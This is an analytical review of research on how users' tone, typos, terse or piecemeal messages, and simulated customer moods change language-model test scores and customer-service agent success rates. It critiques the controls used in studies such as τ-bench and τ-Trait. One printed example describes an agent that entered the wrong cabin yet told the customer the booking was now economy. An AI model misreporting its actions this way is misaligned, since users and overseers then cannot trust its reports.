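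On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the researchers also report results for a fourth model, GPT-OSS. The largest loss from an emotional opening was 1.8 points, when GPT-OSS received an angry one, and the largest gain was about half a point. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the problem made little difference. The researchers did not include a version padded with neutral text, so even the 1.8-point loss could come from the extra length rather than the emotion.

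Paraphrasing the problem lowered scores more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. This is only weak evidence that wording matters more than emotion, because each emotion had its own paraphrase and none was neutral. The paper also doesn't explain how the paraphrases were written or how anyone checked that they preserved the mathematics. The surprised paraphrase lowered scores the most for all four models, by 6.6 to 7.8 points, while a surprised opening sentence lowered them by at most 1.6. Most of that loss probably came from the rewriting, which may simply have made a condition in the problem less clear.

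Stronger emotional wording made little difference. On the medical questions, changing "I am afraid" to "I am very afraid" or "I am extremely afraid" produced at most a mild downward trend. Who wrote the sentences didn't seem to matter much either. Four graduate students wrote emotional openings for 250 medical questions, of which 219 had usable answers, and Qwen3-14B scored about the same with these as with GPT-4o's. But the students wrote their openings on request, for example "I'm frustrated by this ethical dilemma in medical practice," so the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to what a frustrated person types unprompted.

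Results varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another, so some of the near-zero averages came from gains and losses cancelling out. To check whether the pattern was more than noise, the researchers trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, then tested it on new questions. It did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions on all five benchmarks tested. This is weak evidence that the right emotion depends on the question, because a program that always chose the emotion with the best training results could also beat the average. Comparing the program with the best fixed emotion would be a better test.

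### Emotion mixed into the problem

*TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) is the closest real counterpart to the three-message comparison, but it mixed emotion into the problem itself. One GSM8K problem asks how far Elvis is from home after driving west for 5 hours and east for 8, at 18 miles per hour. The answer is 54 miles. In the disgusted version, Elvis has to "slobber his way back east" at a "pathetic average speed". A small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, answered that version with 234, the total distance driven.

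The full test used 900 mathematics and science problems, each rewritten in six emotions, with checks that the quantities and relationships had stayed the same. Across 18 models, emotional rewriting typically lowered scores by 2 to 10 points, though some losses were smaller and a few scores on the easiest set rose. Disgust reduced scores the most, by an average of 6.4 points, followed by fear at 5.2. Anger, probably the most relevant emotion for an irritated tester, reduced them by 2.6.

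Dokme and colleagues then had another model write unemotional paraphrases of the same length as the emotional versions. The paraphrases changed accuracy by only about one point, in no consistent direction. Archaic and bureaucratic versions did not lower accuracy, but versions with revolting content and no emotion words lowered it by about 3.5 points. Vivid content may therefore explain part of the effect of disgust.

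In the printed example, the paraphrase matches the emotional version's length but is less heavily rewritten. It keeps the original sentences about Elvis and adds words like "steadily" and "promptly", while the disgusted version rewords the whole problem. A second control matches the amount of rewriting better. For this control, the researchers turned each emotional version back into neutral language without showing the translating program the original. The result was shorter, 35 words against 56 in the Elvis example.

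This second control suggests that emotion matters less for the strongest models. On GSM8K, without a request for step-by-step reasoning, the 12 open models averaged 78.6% on the original problems, 73.5% on the emotional ones and 77.4% on the neutralised ones, so removing the emotion recovered most of the loss. The six frontier models averaged 96.5%, 94.2% and 95.0%, so most of their smaller loss remained. GPT-5.4 scored 97.0% on the originals and 95.8% on both the emotional and the neutralised problems. The neutralised versions may retain some damage from the emotional versions, but GPT-5.4's result is no evidence that emotion, rather than rewriting, lowered its score. On the science questions, however, neutralising recovered most of the frontier models' loss.

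The two studies are compatible if models can easily ignore an outburst before a question but have more trouble when emotional language surrounds the numbers they need. This would also fit Joshi and colleagues' distractor control, in which any irrelevant remark seemed to lower performance slightly. Testers could write either kind of message, but they are unlikely to insult the characters in a mathematics problem, and Dokme and colleagues leave messages in a user's own voice to future work.

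### Sensitive models or strict scoring?

Well before researchers studied emotion, they knew that wording could affect scores. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues found that minor changes in a prompt's formatting could shift accuracy by up to 76 points on some tasks. Kumar and Dobariya recount that model rankings also correlated only weakly between prompt formats. If that were typical of current models, a test meant to measure the effect of tone could easily be measuring the effect of punctuation instead.

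Much of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded prompt templates. They compared rigid scoring methods with having another language model judge whether the answer was right. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method used only the probabilities a model assigned to the options, not what it would write.

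Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point under the judge. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the automatic scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, rankings were equally stable under both methods. So a program can score fairly if it accepts right answers in unexpected forms.

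People also graded some of the answers. All 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on 73% of the questions and on 52% of a set of very hard science questions. So wording changed the result on a substantial share of individual questions, even where it barely changed the average.

The wording of prompts can also affect model judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent sets of judging instructions on ten questions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same reply under both sets on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. This does little to undermine the results of Hua and colleagues, because ten questions is a very small sample and choosing the better of two replies is harder than checking an answer against a known solution.

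Strict scoring could exaggerate the effect of tone in the same way. If an insult leads a model to apologise before it answers, a scoring program that accepts only a single letter may mark a correct reply wrong. Reading a sample of the replies that scored zero is a quick way to check for this.

### Terse, rambling and careless messages

With short messages, what matters is whether they leave out information or just put it in fewer words.

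*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) separated emotion from wording and length for coding agents, AI systems that find and change the relevant parts of a program on their own. Of 718 opening requests from real users, about 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with minor details such as a link, compared with 7% of the tasks in two standard benchmarks. The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests. All seven models solved fewer of the rewritten tasks than of the originals, with an average drop of 6.4 points.

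Casual style explained little of this. When the rewritten requests kept all the original information, the average score of the four models in this part of the study did not change on bug fixes and fell 1.8 points on requests for new features, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Removing the description of what the program should have done lowered scores on bug fixes by an average of 8.0 points. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug and the details of the user's computer system made no measurable difference. A grumpy one-line request may therefore work well if it says what the program should have done.

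The realistic requests also changed the ranking, but this is weaker evidence. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, but it beat Qwen3.7 Plus by only half a point. The paper reports a significant 3.7-point shift between these two models, while the scores in its table imply a shift of 1.5 points.

Rambling seems to do less harm than omission, at least when the extra words carry no content. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that adding "um" and "you know" barely affected four open models on four reasoning benchmarks. But when one word in ten was mistyped with a letter from a neighbouring key, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning switched on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

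Zhu and colleagues argue that typing errors lower scores because they break words into unfamiliar pieces, not because the extra pieces make the input longer. Their length-matched test gives only mixed support. Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.4% of 500 mathematics problems in clean text, 66.2% with neutral padding, 64.2% with wrong keys and 68.2% with swapped letters, so padding lowered the score more than swapped letters did. In the main experiment, swapped letters at the same rate had cut this model's score to 42.0%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and it's unclear how often tired testers make that many mistakes.

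### Information that arrives in pieces

People who write short messages often supply the missing facts later, as some participants did in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a model's performance by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a simulated user starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later reveals how many snowballs Jay can make in an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

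The researchers compared three ways of giving the same information: the original instruction, all the pieces as a list in one message, and one piece per message. The list plays a similar role to the padded message, since it has the new wording without the delay. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, giving one piece per message reduced performance by an average of 39%. Rewording explained little of this loss, since the list preserved 95.1% of the original performance.

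Models often guessed at the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then stuck to it. Their best attempts were only 16% worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

Repetition helped somewhat, so wordy users may sometimes get better results. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% with one new piece per message and 65.3% when each message repeated all the earlier pieces. A complete summary at the end raised the score to 76.6%, still well below the 93.0% with the original instruction.

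Newer models still have this weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran five models on the same kinds of task and found average losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and left the user's messages unchanged, final scores rose by an average of 6.9 points in a set of 264 conversations. Repeating the word to match each original reply's length gave almost the same gain, 6.8 points. Some of the harm therefore came from what the models had written earlier, and shortening the conversation did not explain the improvement.

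*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) found a smaller loss when ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, could search a collection of documents. Giving questions in pieces lowered answer quality by an average of 11.7%, even though the scoring counted the best answer in each conversation. For some search methods, much of the loss came from rewording, which made the search less likely to find the right documents. The list version matters more here, because without it the researchers could have mistaken a failed search for an effect of the conversation.

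In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training that included examples of holding back an answer raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on instructions given in pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%. Testers who give instructions in pieces may therefore lower the scores of models without such training more than those of models with it.

All these conversations used simulated users who eventually revealed everything. The experiments show what happens when information arrives late, but not whether tiredness or irritation makes people provide it late.

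### Tone and the cost of an answer

Tone can change an answer's length even when it hardly changes its accuracy. AI companies commonly charge by the token, so a longer answer costs more. In the experiment with step-by-step reasoning and seven tones, Kumar and Dobariya also counted the tokens in each reply.

| Model | Shortest average reply | Longest average reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 223 tokens (rude) | 291 tokens (flattering) |
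| GPT-5-nano | 1,199 (rude) | 1,379 (very polite) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 725 (rude) | 942 (threatening) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1,222 (neutral) | 2,195 (polite) |

The headline figure is a 44.3% variation in reply length for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, calculated as a share of its longest replies. Those replies, which followed the polite opening, were 80% longer than its shortest.

The openings were similar in length but gave different instructions. The rude one demanded no extra text, the very rude one demanded an answer "without any useless commentary", and even the neutral one asked for a single letter. Three of the models may therefore have given short replies because they were told to be brief. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's replies, however, were 35% longer after the rude opening than after the neutral one.

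The three friendly openings (flattering, very polite and polite) did not mention length, so they make a fairer comparison. Average reply length differed among them by 5% or less for three models and by 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. This comparison leaves out hostile tones. Testing those would require a rude opening that doesn't ask for a short reply, or a polite one that does.

Longer replies can also affect scores. If a test limits the number of tokens, a model may run out before it reaches its answer. If people grade the replies, they often favour long ones.

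## Do impatient or confused users make AI agents fail?

An AI agent looks things up, changes records and asks its user for missing details, so a difficult user has many chances to make it fail. Researchers have studied this mostly in customer service, where a program can check the result of a conversation, such as a cancelled order. A language model usually plays the customer, so these experiments test the effect of a simulated user's manner on the agent's success, not the effect of a real person's mood.

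### A customer, a rulebook and a database

Much of this work builds on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which a language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline. The model follows instructions, hidden from the agent, about who the customer is and what they want. The agent has the company's written policies and tools for reading and changing its records. After each conversation, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent's messages contained the facts the customer needed. The test has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, the same 165 on which Zhou and colleagues compared real and simulated customers.

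In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it processes the return, changes nothing else and mentions 54.04 and 41.64. It would pass even if it broke the shop's policy by never asking her to confirm.

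τ-bench has included moods from the start: one simulated user's instructions end with "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." But this mood is tied to one particular task, so if agents do badly on it, the reason may be the task's difficulty rather than the user's mood.

Yao and colleagues ran trials and rewrote the instructions until each task had only one correct outcome. If the instructions didn't say how the customer wanted to pay, for example, the simulated customer might pick a different card each time, and an agent that obeyed could fail. A study that changes the customer's manner has to keep one correct outcome per task. If it also changes the customer's goal or information, it gives the agent a different task.

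Small effects can grow over a conversation because a single mistake can spoil the outcome. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete about 74% of ten-step tasks without a mistake. If a customer's outbursts lowered its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points per step, roughly the drop that an irrelevant remark caused in frontier models on single questions, it would complete about 64%. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which would shrink the difference. But conversations also have risks that single questions lack. A customer can get angrier with each bad reply, withhold a booking number or leave early, and an agent can issue a refund that it can't reverse.

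Agents' results also vary when the customer's instructions stay the same. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on one try, but its chance of completing the same task on all eight of eight tries was about 25%. A few runs per task can therefore easily give a misleading estimate of how a change in the customer's manner affects the results.

### Steering a simulated customer

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest effects. The researchers wanted simulated customers who would stay impatient, confused, sceptical or incoherent throughout a conversation. Telling a model to act that way works poorly, and human annotators saw the trait fade over ten-turn conversations in 94.3% of cases. Their own method, TraitBasis, instead changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

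To make an impatient customer, they start with four pairs of conversations. Within a pair, the prompt and the customer's intent are the same, but the customer's replies are more impatient in one conversation than in the other. They run all eight through Llama-3.1-8B, the small model that plays the customer, and record its activations at one of its layers for every token. Averaging over the tokens gives one list of numbers per conversation. They subtract the calmer list from the more impatient one in each pair, then average the four differences:

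impatience vector = average of (more impatient conversation − calmer conversation).

Whatever the two conversations share, such as the topic, should mostly cancel out. The remaining numbers describe a direction in which the activations move when the text gets more impatient. While the model writes the customer's messages, the researchers push its activations in that direction:

new activations = old activations + strength × impatience vector.

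Increasing the vector's strength makes the customer more impatient. Five annotators read sample conversations to choose the layer where the vector worked best. The model needs no retraining, and the vector also works on topics the four pairs don't cover.

With this method, the trait faded in only 22.9% of conversations and grew stronger in 52.4%. Annotators also tended to find these customers more realistic than those from other methods. None of the comparisons included real customers, though, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes simulated users as unreliable proxies for human ones.

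He et al. put the steered customers into τ-bench, added 35 telecom and telehealth tasks, and called the result τ-Trait. They ran every task three times with each of four agents, all now old. The table shows how much each agent's success rate changed relative to its rate without the trait. The averages cover all four traits.

| Agent | Shop, impatient customer | Shop, confused customer | Shop, average | Airline, average | Telecom and telehealth, average |
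|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | −2.6% | −5.4% | −2.1% | −13.2% | −5.5% |
| GPT-4o | −25.9% | −34.2% | −28.1% | −5.7% | −12.8% |
| Kimi K2 | −31.2% | −45.7% | −30.0% | −8.7% | −12.2% |
| GPT-5 | −62.6% | −44.1% | −39.6% | −20.4% | −19.9% |

These are percentages of the original score, not percentage points. GPT-4o completed 55% of the shop tasks when the unsteered Llama model played the customer. A 25.9% fall would take that to about 41%, a loss of 14 percentage points.

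The paper's summaries don't match its table. The published abstract gives an average loss of 4% to 20%, while the abstract that He and colleagues posted online in June 2026 gives 2% to 30%. The second range fits the table's averages if GPT-5, which lost nearly 40% on average in the shop, is excluded. The text gives the largest single loss as 46%, for Kimi K2 with confused customers, which also leaves out GPT-5's loss of 62.6%. The 4% to 20% range is harder to trace. Averaging each agent's results over the table's three columns of averages gives losses from 7% for GLM-4.5 to 27% for GPT-5.

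If the shop results are right, the customer's manner could easily reverse a ranking, and impatience would be a strong moderator, as tiredness was for the two coding assistants. With impatient customers, GPT-5 would stay ahead of GLM-4.5 only if its original score had been more than 2.6 times GLM-4.5's.

No single trait was always the worst. Confusion caused the largest loss in seven of the 12 combinations of agent and domain. Impatience did the most damage to GPT-5 in the shop domain but the least in telecom and telehealth, where it lowered performance by 11.5%.

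### Did the task stay the same?

Chance can't plausibly explain GPT-5's 62.6% fall, which is based on about 345 conversations if τ-Trait includes all 115 shop tasks. Many of the smaller changes are much less certain, and the table gives no margins of error. The 35 telecom and telehealth tasks provide only 105 conversations per trait. GPT-4o's losses on those tasks ranged from 9% to 17%, but if the conversations are independent, the gap between two scores has a standard error of about seven points, or 15% of GPT-4o's starting score.

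*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates of 50% and 100% for different simulated personalities on the same task. This evidence is even thinner, because the customer-support test had only 19 conversations for 20 combinations of task and personality.

A more serious problem is that steering may make the simulated customer worse at following its instructions as well as more impatient. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and steering pushes its activations away from their normal range. An equally strong push in an unrelated direction would test whether this is happening. Even without steering, the agent's score changed by about 5 to 11 points when Llama played the customer instead of GPT-4o, rising in two domains and falling in the other two.

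One printed conversation shows how a sceptical customer can change the task. Omar Davis wants to downgrade all his business-class flights to economy and find out how much he has saved. His instructions already describe him as "emotional and a bit angry", but willing to cooperate. With the standard simulated customer, Kimi K2 found five business-class bookings and completed the task. The customer steered to be sceptical asked why he should bother giving details, then offered his user ID and said "that's the only thing I'm cooperating with right now". Kimi K2 processed one booking, entered "business" as the new cabin and told him the booking was now economy. He ended the conversation without mentioning the other flights.

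Much of this failure was the agent's fault, since it entered the wrong cabin and could have used the ID to find all five bookings. But the customer also ignored an instruction to cooperate and left with most of his request undone. Muyu He and colleagues defend such withholding as a fair stress test because the customer gives in if the agent persists. Their evaluation of TraitBasis covered how realistic, strong, steady and easy to combine the traits were, which doesn't establish that a steered customer still passed on every necessary fact.

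Confusion is even harder to separate from missing information. One annotator guide described a confused customer as forgetful and lost in the details, so some loss of information is practically part of the definition.

The same doubt applies to another test, which checks whether an agent calls the right software functions with the right details. The steered model rewrote the requests in 200 tasks while trying to preserve their intent. Losses ranged from 41% to 68% for GPT-4o and from 48% to 80% for Kimi K2. If a small model garbled one date or file name while making a request sound sceptical, even a perfect agent would fail that task.

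If real passengers withhold as much information, an airline's test should still include this effect. But to show that agents cope badly with an impatient *manner*, a test needs customers who are unpleasant but still give all the information the task requires.

### Impatience with nothing left out

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulated such customers. The researchers split each customer's goal into pieces of information, and a language model tracked which pieces the customer had given. If the customer tried to leave before giving them all, the system added the missing ones to the customer's last message. The researchers also reran any conversation that failed a final check. On the first attempt, 37 of 1,230 conversations failed, and about half of those failures were mistakes by the checker.

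They compared ordinary customers with four difficult kinds. Some asked for services the agent couldn't provide, some made small talk, some sent cut-off or very brief messages, and some lost their temper. Five agents faced them all on 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 booking tasks from a benchmark called MultiWOZ, four times each. The published success rates give these average losses:

| Customer's behaviour | Relative loss, both benchmarks | Loss on τ-bench alone |
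|---|---|---|
| Impatience | 10.6% | 2.9 points |
| Asking for unavailable services | 12.3% | 3.0 points |
| Incomplete messages | 17.7% | 1.9 points |
| Small talk | 29.1% | 7.0 points |

Across the two benchmarks together, impatience did less damage than the other behaviours, as Shim and colleagues conclude. On τ-bench alone, however, it was about as harmful as requests for unavailable services and more harmful than incomplete messages. All five agents did slightly worse on τ-bench with impatient customers. GPT-4.1-mini fell only from 45.5% to 45.1%, while Llama-3.1-70B fell the most, by four points.

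The agents did apologise much more. On τ-bench, apologies rose from 2% to 12% of GPT-4.1-mini's messages and from 21% to 38% of Llama-3.1-70B's. The researchers suggest that apologising uses up the 30 steps allowed per conversation and makes the customer angrier, but their evidence for this is mixed. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-nano apologised in 36% of its messages to impatient customers and still scored slightly higher with them than with ordinary ones. Raising the limit to 50 steps left Qwen3-30B's score with impatient customers at 41.0%, about seven points below its score with ordinary ones, so running out of steps was not its main difficulty.

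The customers' impatience also started later than in τ-Trait. Shim and colleagues let customers lose their temper only after the agent had reported a failure, or had all the information but still hadn't solved the problem. Each further disappointment made an outburst more likely, and the customer stayed cynical after the first outburst. This design makes anger a mediator, since a more competent agent provokes less of it. Many agents therefore already had what they needed when the abuse began. A tester who starts in a bad mood is more like the customers in τ-Trait.

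The researchers probably also made the effect look smaller by removing the agent's option to hand a customer over to a human, which the original τ-bench allows. In an earlier trial with that option, GPT-4.1-mini handed over 17 times in 240 conversations with ordinary customers and 87 times in 240 with impatient ones. The researchers also removed the eight tasks in which a handover was the right answer. They wanted results that would apply to systems without human backup, but in a system that has it, impatience may cause many more failures than they measured.

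The two studies report success rates for different agents, so the large drops in τ-Trait could also come from the choice of agents. Still, the comparison suggests that an impatient manner alone lowers an agent's success rate by a few points, and that larger drops require something more, such as missing facts, users leaving early, or hostility from the first message.

The measured effect also depends on how researchers simulate the behaviour. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini completed about 93% of tasks for ordinary customers under both methods. For customers who were both impatient and terse, it completed 80.1% in the full simulation, but 92.4% when the behaviour came only from an instruction in the customer's prompt. Someone who tests an agent by simply telling the simulated customer to "be impatient" may wrongly conclude that impatience is harmless.

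### Frustrated customers who still answer questions

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tests customer support agents that various AI models build from company documents. The agents handle tickets for an airline and a company that runs AI models for other businesses. The benchmark gives simulated customers 14 behaviours, including plain cooperation, while keeping each customer's facts and the correct outcome fixed. The agents and simulated customers all run on GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. Frustrated customers are instructed to complain, sound annoyed and say that this is taking too long, but "Still answer support's questions from the facts."

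Agents resolved 66% of tickets from plain customers and a smaller share from frustrated ones. Frustration lowered the success rate less than three other behaviours did. The worst was self-correction, in which the customer gets a detail wrong and corrects it in the next message. It cut the success rate to less than half that for plain customers. The next most damaging behaviours were demanding to speak to a person and sounding too alarmed or too calm for the problem.

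Agents scored lower with all 13 difficult behaviours than with plain cooperation, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers never compared a frustrated and a plain customer on the same ticket. Each ticket had only one behaviour, and spreading the 601 tickets in this part of the benchmark evenly would give about 43 to each. Every difficult behaviour is compared with the same plain tickets, so if those happened to be easy, all 13 would look harmful. Even if behaviour made no difference, plain cooperation would score highest by chance one time in 14. The fall under self-correction is too large for this to be a likely explanation, but a modest fall under frustration could partly reflect harder tickets. Running each ticket with both kinds of customer would separate the effect of behaviour from that of ticket difficulty.

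Devanathan and colleagues attribute the entire drop to agents' failure to gather information. Agents did get a smaller share of the decisive facts from difficult customers than from plain ones, from whom they got 75%. But ticket difficulty could account for some of the drop. The researchers also found that a customer's emotional tone led agents to assign the wrong priority to tickets, an error of judgement that can happen even when the agent has every fact. Because GPT-5.6 Sol ran every agent, the results can't show whether frustration hurts some models more than others.

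When customers correct themselves, the agent may not learn the right facts even though the customer knows them. On one airline support ticket, the customer first says that both passengers on a booking flew, but plans to correct this later and say that only one did. In 128 of 141 recorded conversations, the agent issued a credit, usually straight after the first message, and 123 of those 128 conversations ended before the customer made the correction. No attempt at this ticket succeeded. Agents did sometimes succeed on a matching ticket with the same opening message, where the customer stated the number of passengers only once.

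A tired tester might well misremember a detail and correct it a moment later. If so, fatigue could lower an agent's score more than open irritation does, even when the tester stays polite. A test meant to vary only the customer's manner has to check both which facts the customer had and which facts reached the agent before it acted.

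## Do simulated users show the moods of real ones?

Most of the impatient and frustrated customers in tests of AI agents are language models acting out a researcher's idea of those moods. To find out how closely such models resemble people, researchers have had both play the same customers with the same agent, then compared the tone and behaviour in their messages and how often the agent succeeded. These comparisons don't include what the participants felt while typing, so they show differences in mood only as far as mood is visible in the text.

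### Blunt people and courteous models

Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran the largest comparison, in which 451 people and 31 language models played customers messaging an agent, GPT-5.2. The agent mostly did better with simulated customers than with people (up to 77.8% against 63.6%). The researchers searched the customers' messages for particular words and patterns to see how the models differed from the people.

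| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word, such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three messages, and the participant needed eight.

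Courtesy can also hide an agent's mistakes. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The human participant replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised when the agent couldn't match a booking to the trip, and told it to add three bags to that booking anyway.

The researchers combined such comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. For each feature of the messages,

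similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) ÷ (the sum of the two rates).

By this formula, GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. The index averages four groups of these features with separate measures of how well the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings match. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models did not reliably score higher. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

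Simulated users also seem to rate agents too generously. When GPT-5.1 rated the participants' conversations, its scores for how human the agent seemed were higher than the participants' by 55% of the scale, and its overall scores were higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

Four of the 31 models had special training to imitate users or human conversation. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following a complicated role. One of the four sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A lower success rate can therefore result from a simulator playing its part badly, rather than realistically.

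### Instructions to show frustration

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a human user by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. In a test on 50 tasks, its overall match with people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

| Share of messages, except where noted | People | Ordinary prompt | Human-like prompt |
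|---|---|---|---|
| Polite words | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Emotional words, such as "frustrated" or "ugh" | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Customer's words that come in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |

Politeness moved towards the human rate, but uncertainty overshot the human rate. The error in predicting the agent's success with people grew from 0.18 to 0.29, where 0 is a perfect match.

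In the row for emotional words, the ordinary simulator used such words exactly as often as people did on these tasks, which complicates the claim that simulators lack real frustration. It used them less often when instructed to show frustration. These rates are based on very few messages, since 1.3% of the customer messages in 50 conversations is six or seven if each conversation contains about ten. Word searches also miss the frustration of a customer who types "Wrong reservation" twice, and they count emotional words anywhere in a conversation, not just after the agent makes a mistake. The evidence that simulators are too polite is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are too calm.

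This was one prompt tried on one model, so it doesn't rule out better prompts. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that telling simulated users to limit their politeness narrowed the gap in success rates for the groups of people the simulated users had represented worst. One narrow instruction may be easier to get right than six changes at once.

### A good average with large errors behind it

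Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with human participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of the τ-bench shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first removed cues about identity and behaviour from the customers' instructions, so that the script would not set the customer's mood. Simulated customers used polite words in 39.2% of their messages, and people did in 19.9%. The agent also used polite words more often with simulated customers, in 52.0% of its messages compared with 41.1% with people.

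Two studies with different participants found simulated customers roughly two to three times as polite as people. The studies agree less about length. Seshadri and colleagues found that people and simulators sent similar numbers of messages, with similar numbers of words per message. Averages can match even when people mix very short messages with long ones, but the evidence that simulators are too wordy is still weaker than the evidence that they are too polite.

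The researchers chose the 18 tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers ran evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging about 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The gap between these averages is only about five points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. Ignoring direction, the error averaged 15.1 points across all levels of difficulty.

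Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues picked them. They counted a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five trial runs. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of these tasks were easier than they looked. Such bad luck in the trial runs would make results with people look better even if the simulation were perfect. It can't explain the 60% level, where results with people fell below their overall average. But each level contained only three tasks, so one unusual task could change a level's result a lot.

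The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who was to blame in each. With simulated customers, the agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures and the customer alone 40.0%. With people, the agent caused 24.5% and the customer 62.2%. People misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. Tired or bored participants would plausibly do this more often, though the study measured neither fatigue nor boredom.

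A simulator's accuracy also depends on which people it stands in for. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers' average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Even a simulator with perfectly lifelike moods could give a wrong estimate of an agent's performance if it wrote like only some of the agent's users.

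### Changing only the simulated user

Laboratories that test agents on the same tasks may use different models to simulate the customer, which can change the agent's score. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the simulated user, trying seven models. The agent's mean reward, the share of tasks completed averaged over four kinds of business, ranged from 0.644 to 0.796.

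| Kind of business | Tasks | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 114 | 83.3% | 96.5% |
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 92.0% |
| Shop | 114 | 58.8% | 88.6% |
| Banking | 97 | 41.2% | 45.8% |

If one laboratory tested this agent with the most favourable simulator and another with the least favourable, their scores would differ by about 15 points. The simulated user is a confounder here, for reasons unrelated to anyone's mood. Chance explains some of the range, since seven equally good simulators might spread over five or six points with one run per task. Removing one weak simulator, GPT-5.4-mini, halves the range from 15.2 points to 7.6. *Lost in Simulation* found a similar spread of nearly nine points among four simulated users on the 115 shop tasks, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

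Jain and Sandhu also checked whether each simulated user had followed its instructions. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had not followed them. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, as when one simulated telecom customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number. In successful conversations, customers who volunteered information saved the agent an average of about one action in its software tools.

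Early disclosure barely changed the success rate, which was 4.3 points lower on average when it occurred but was often higher. Abandoning or changing the assigned goal was much rarer but lowered success by about 52 points. Agents do better with simulated customers than with people, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute much of the difference to simulators giving all their information at once. If early disclosure matters as little as it did for GPT-5.5, then patience, careful reading of the instructions or some other difference must explain more of the gap. The comparison of success rates wasn't controlled, so the conversations with early disclosure may have involved different tasks from those without it.

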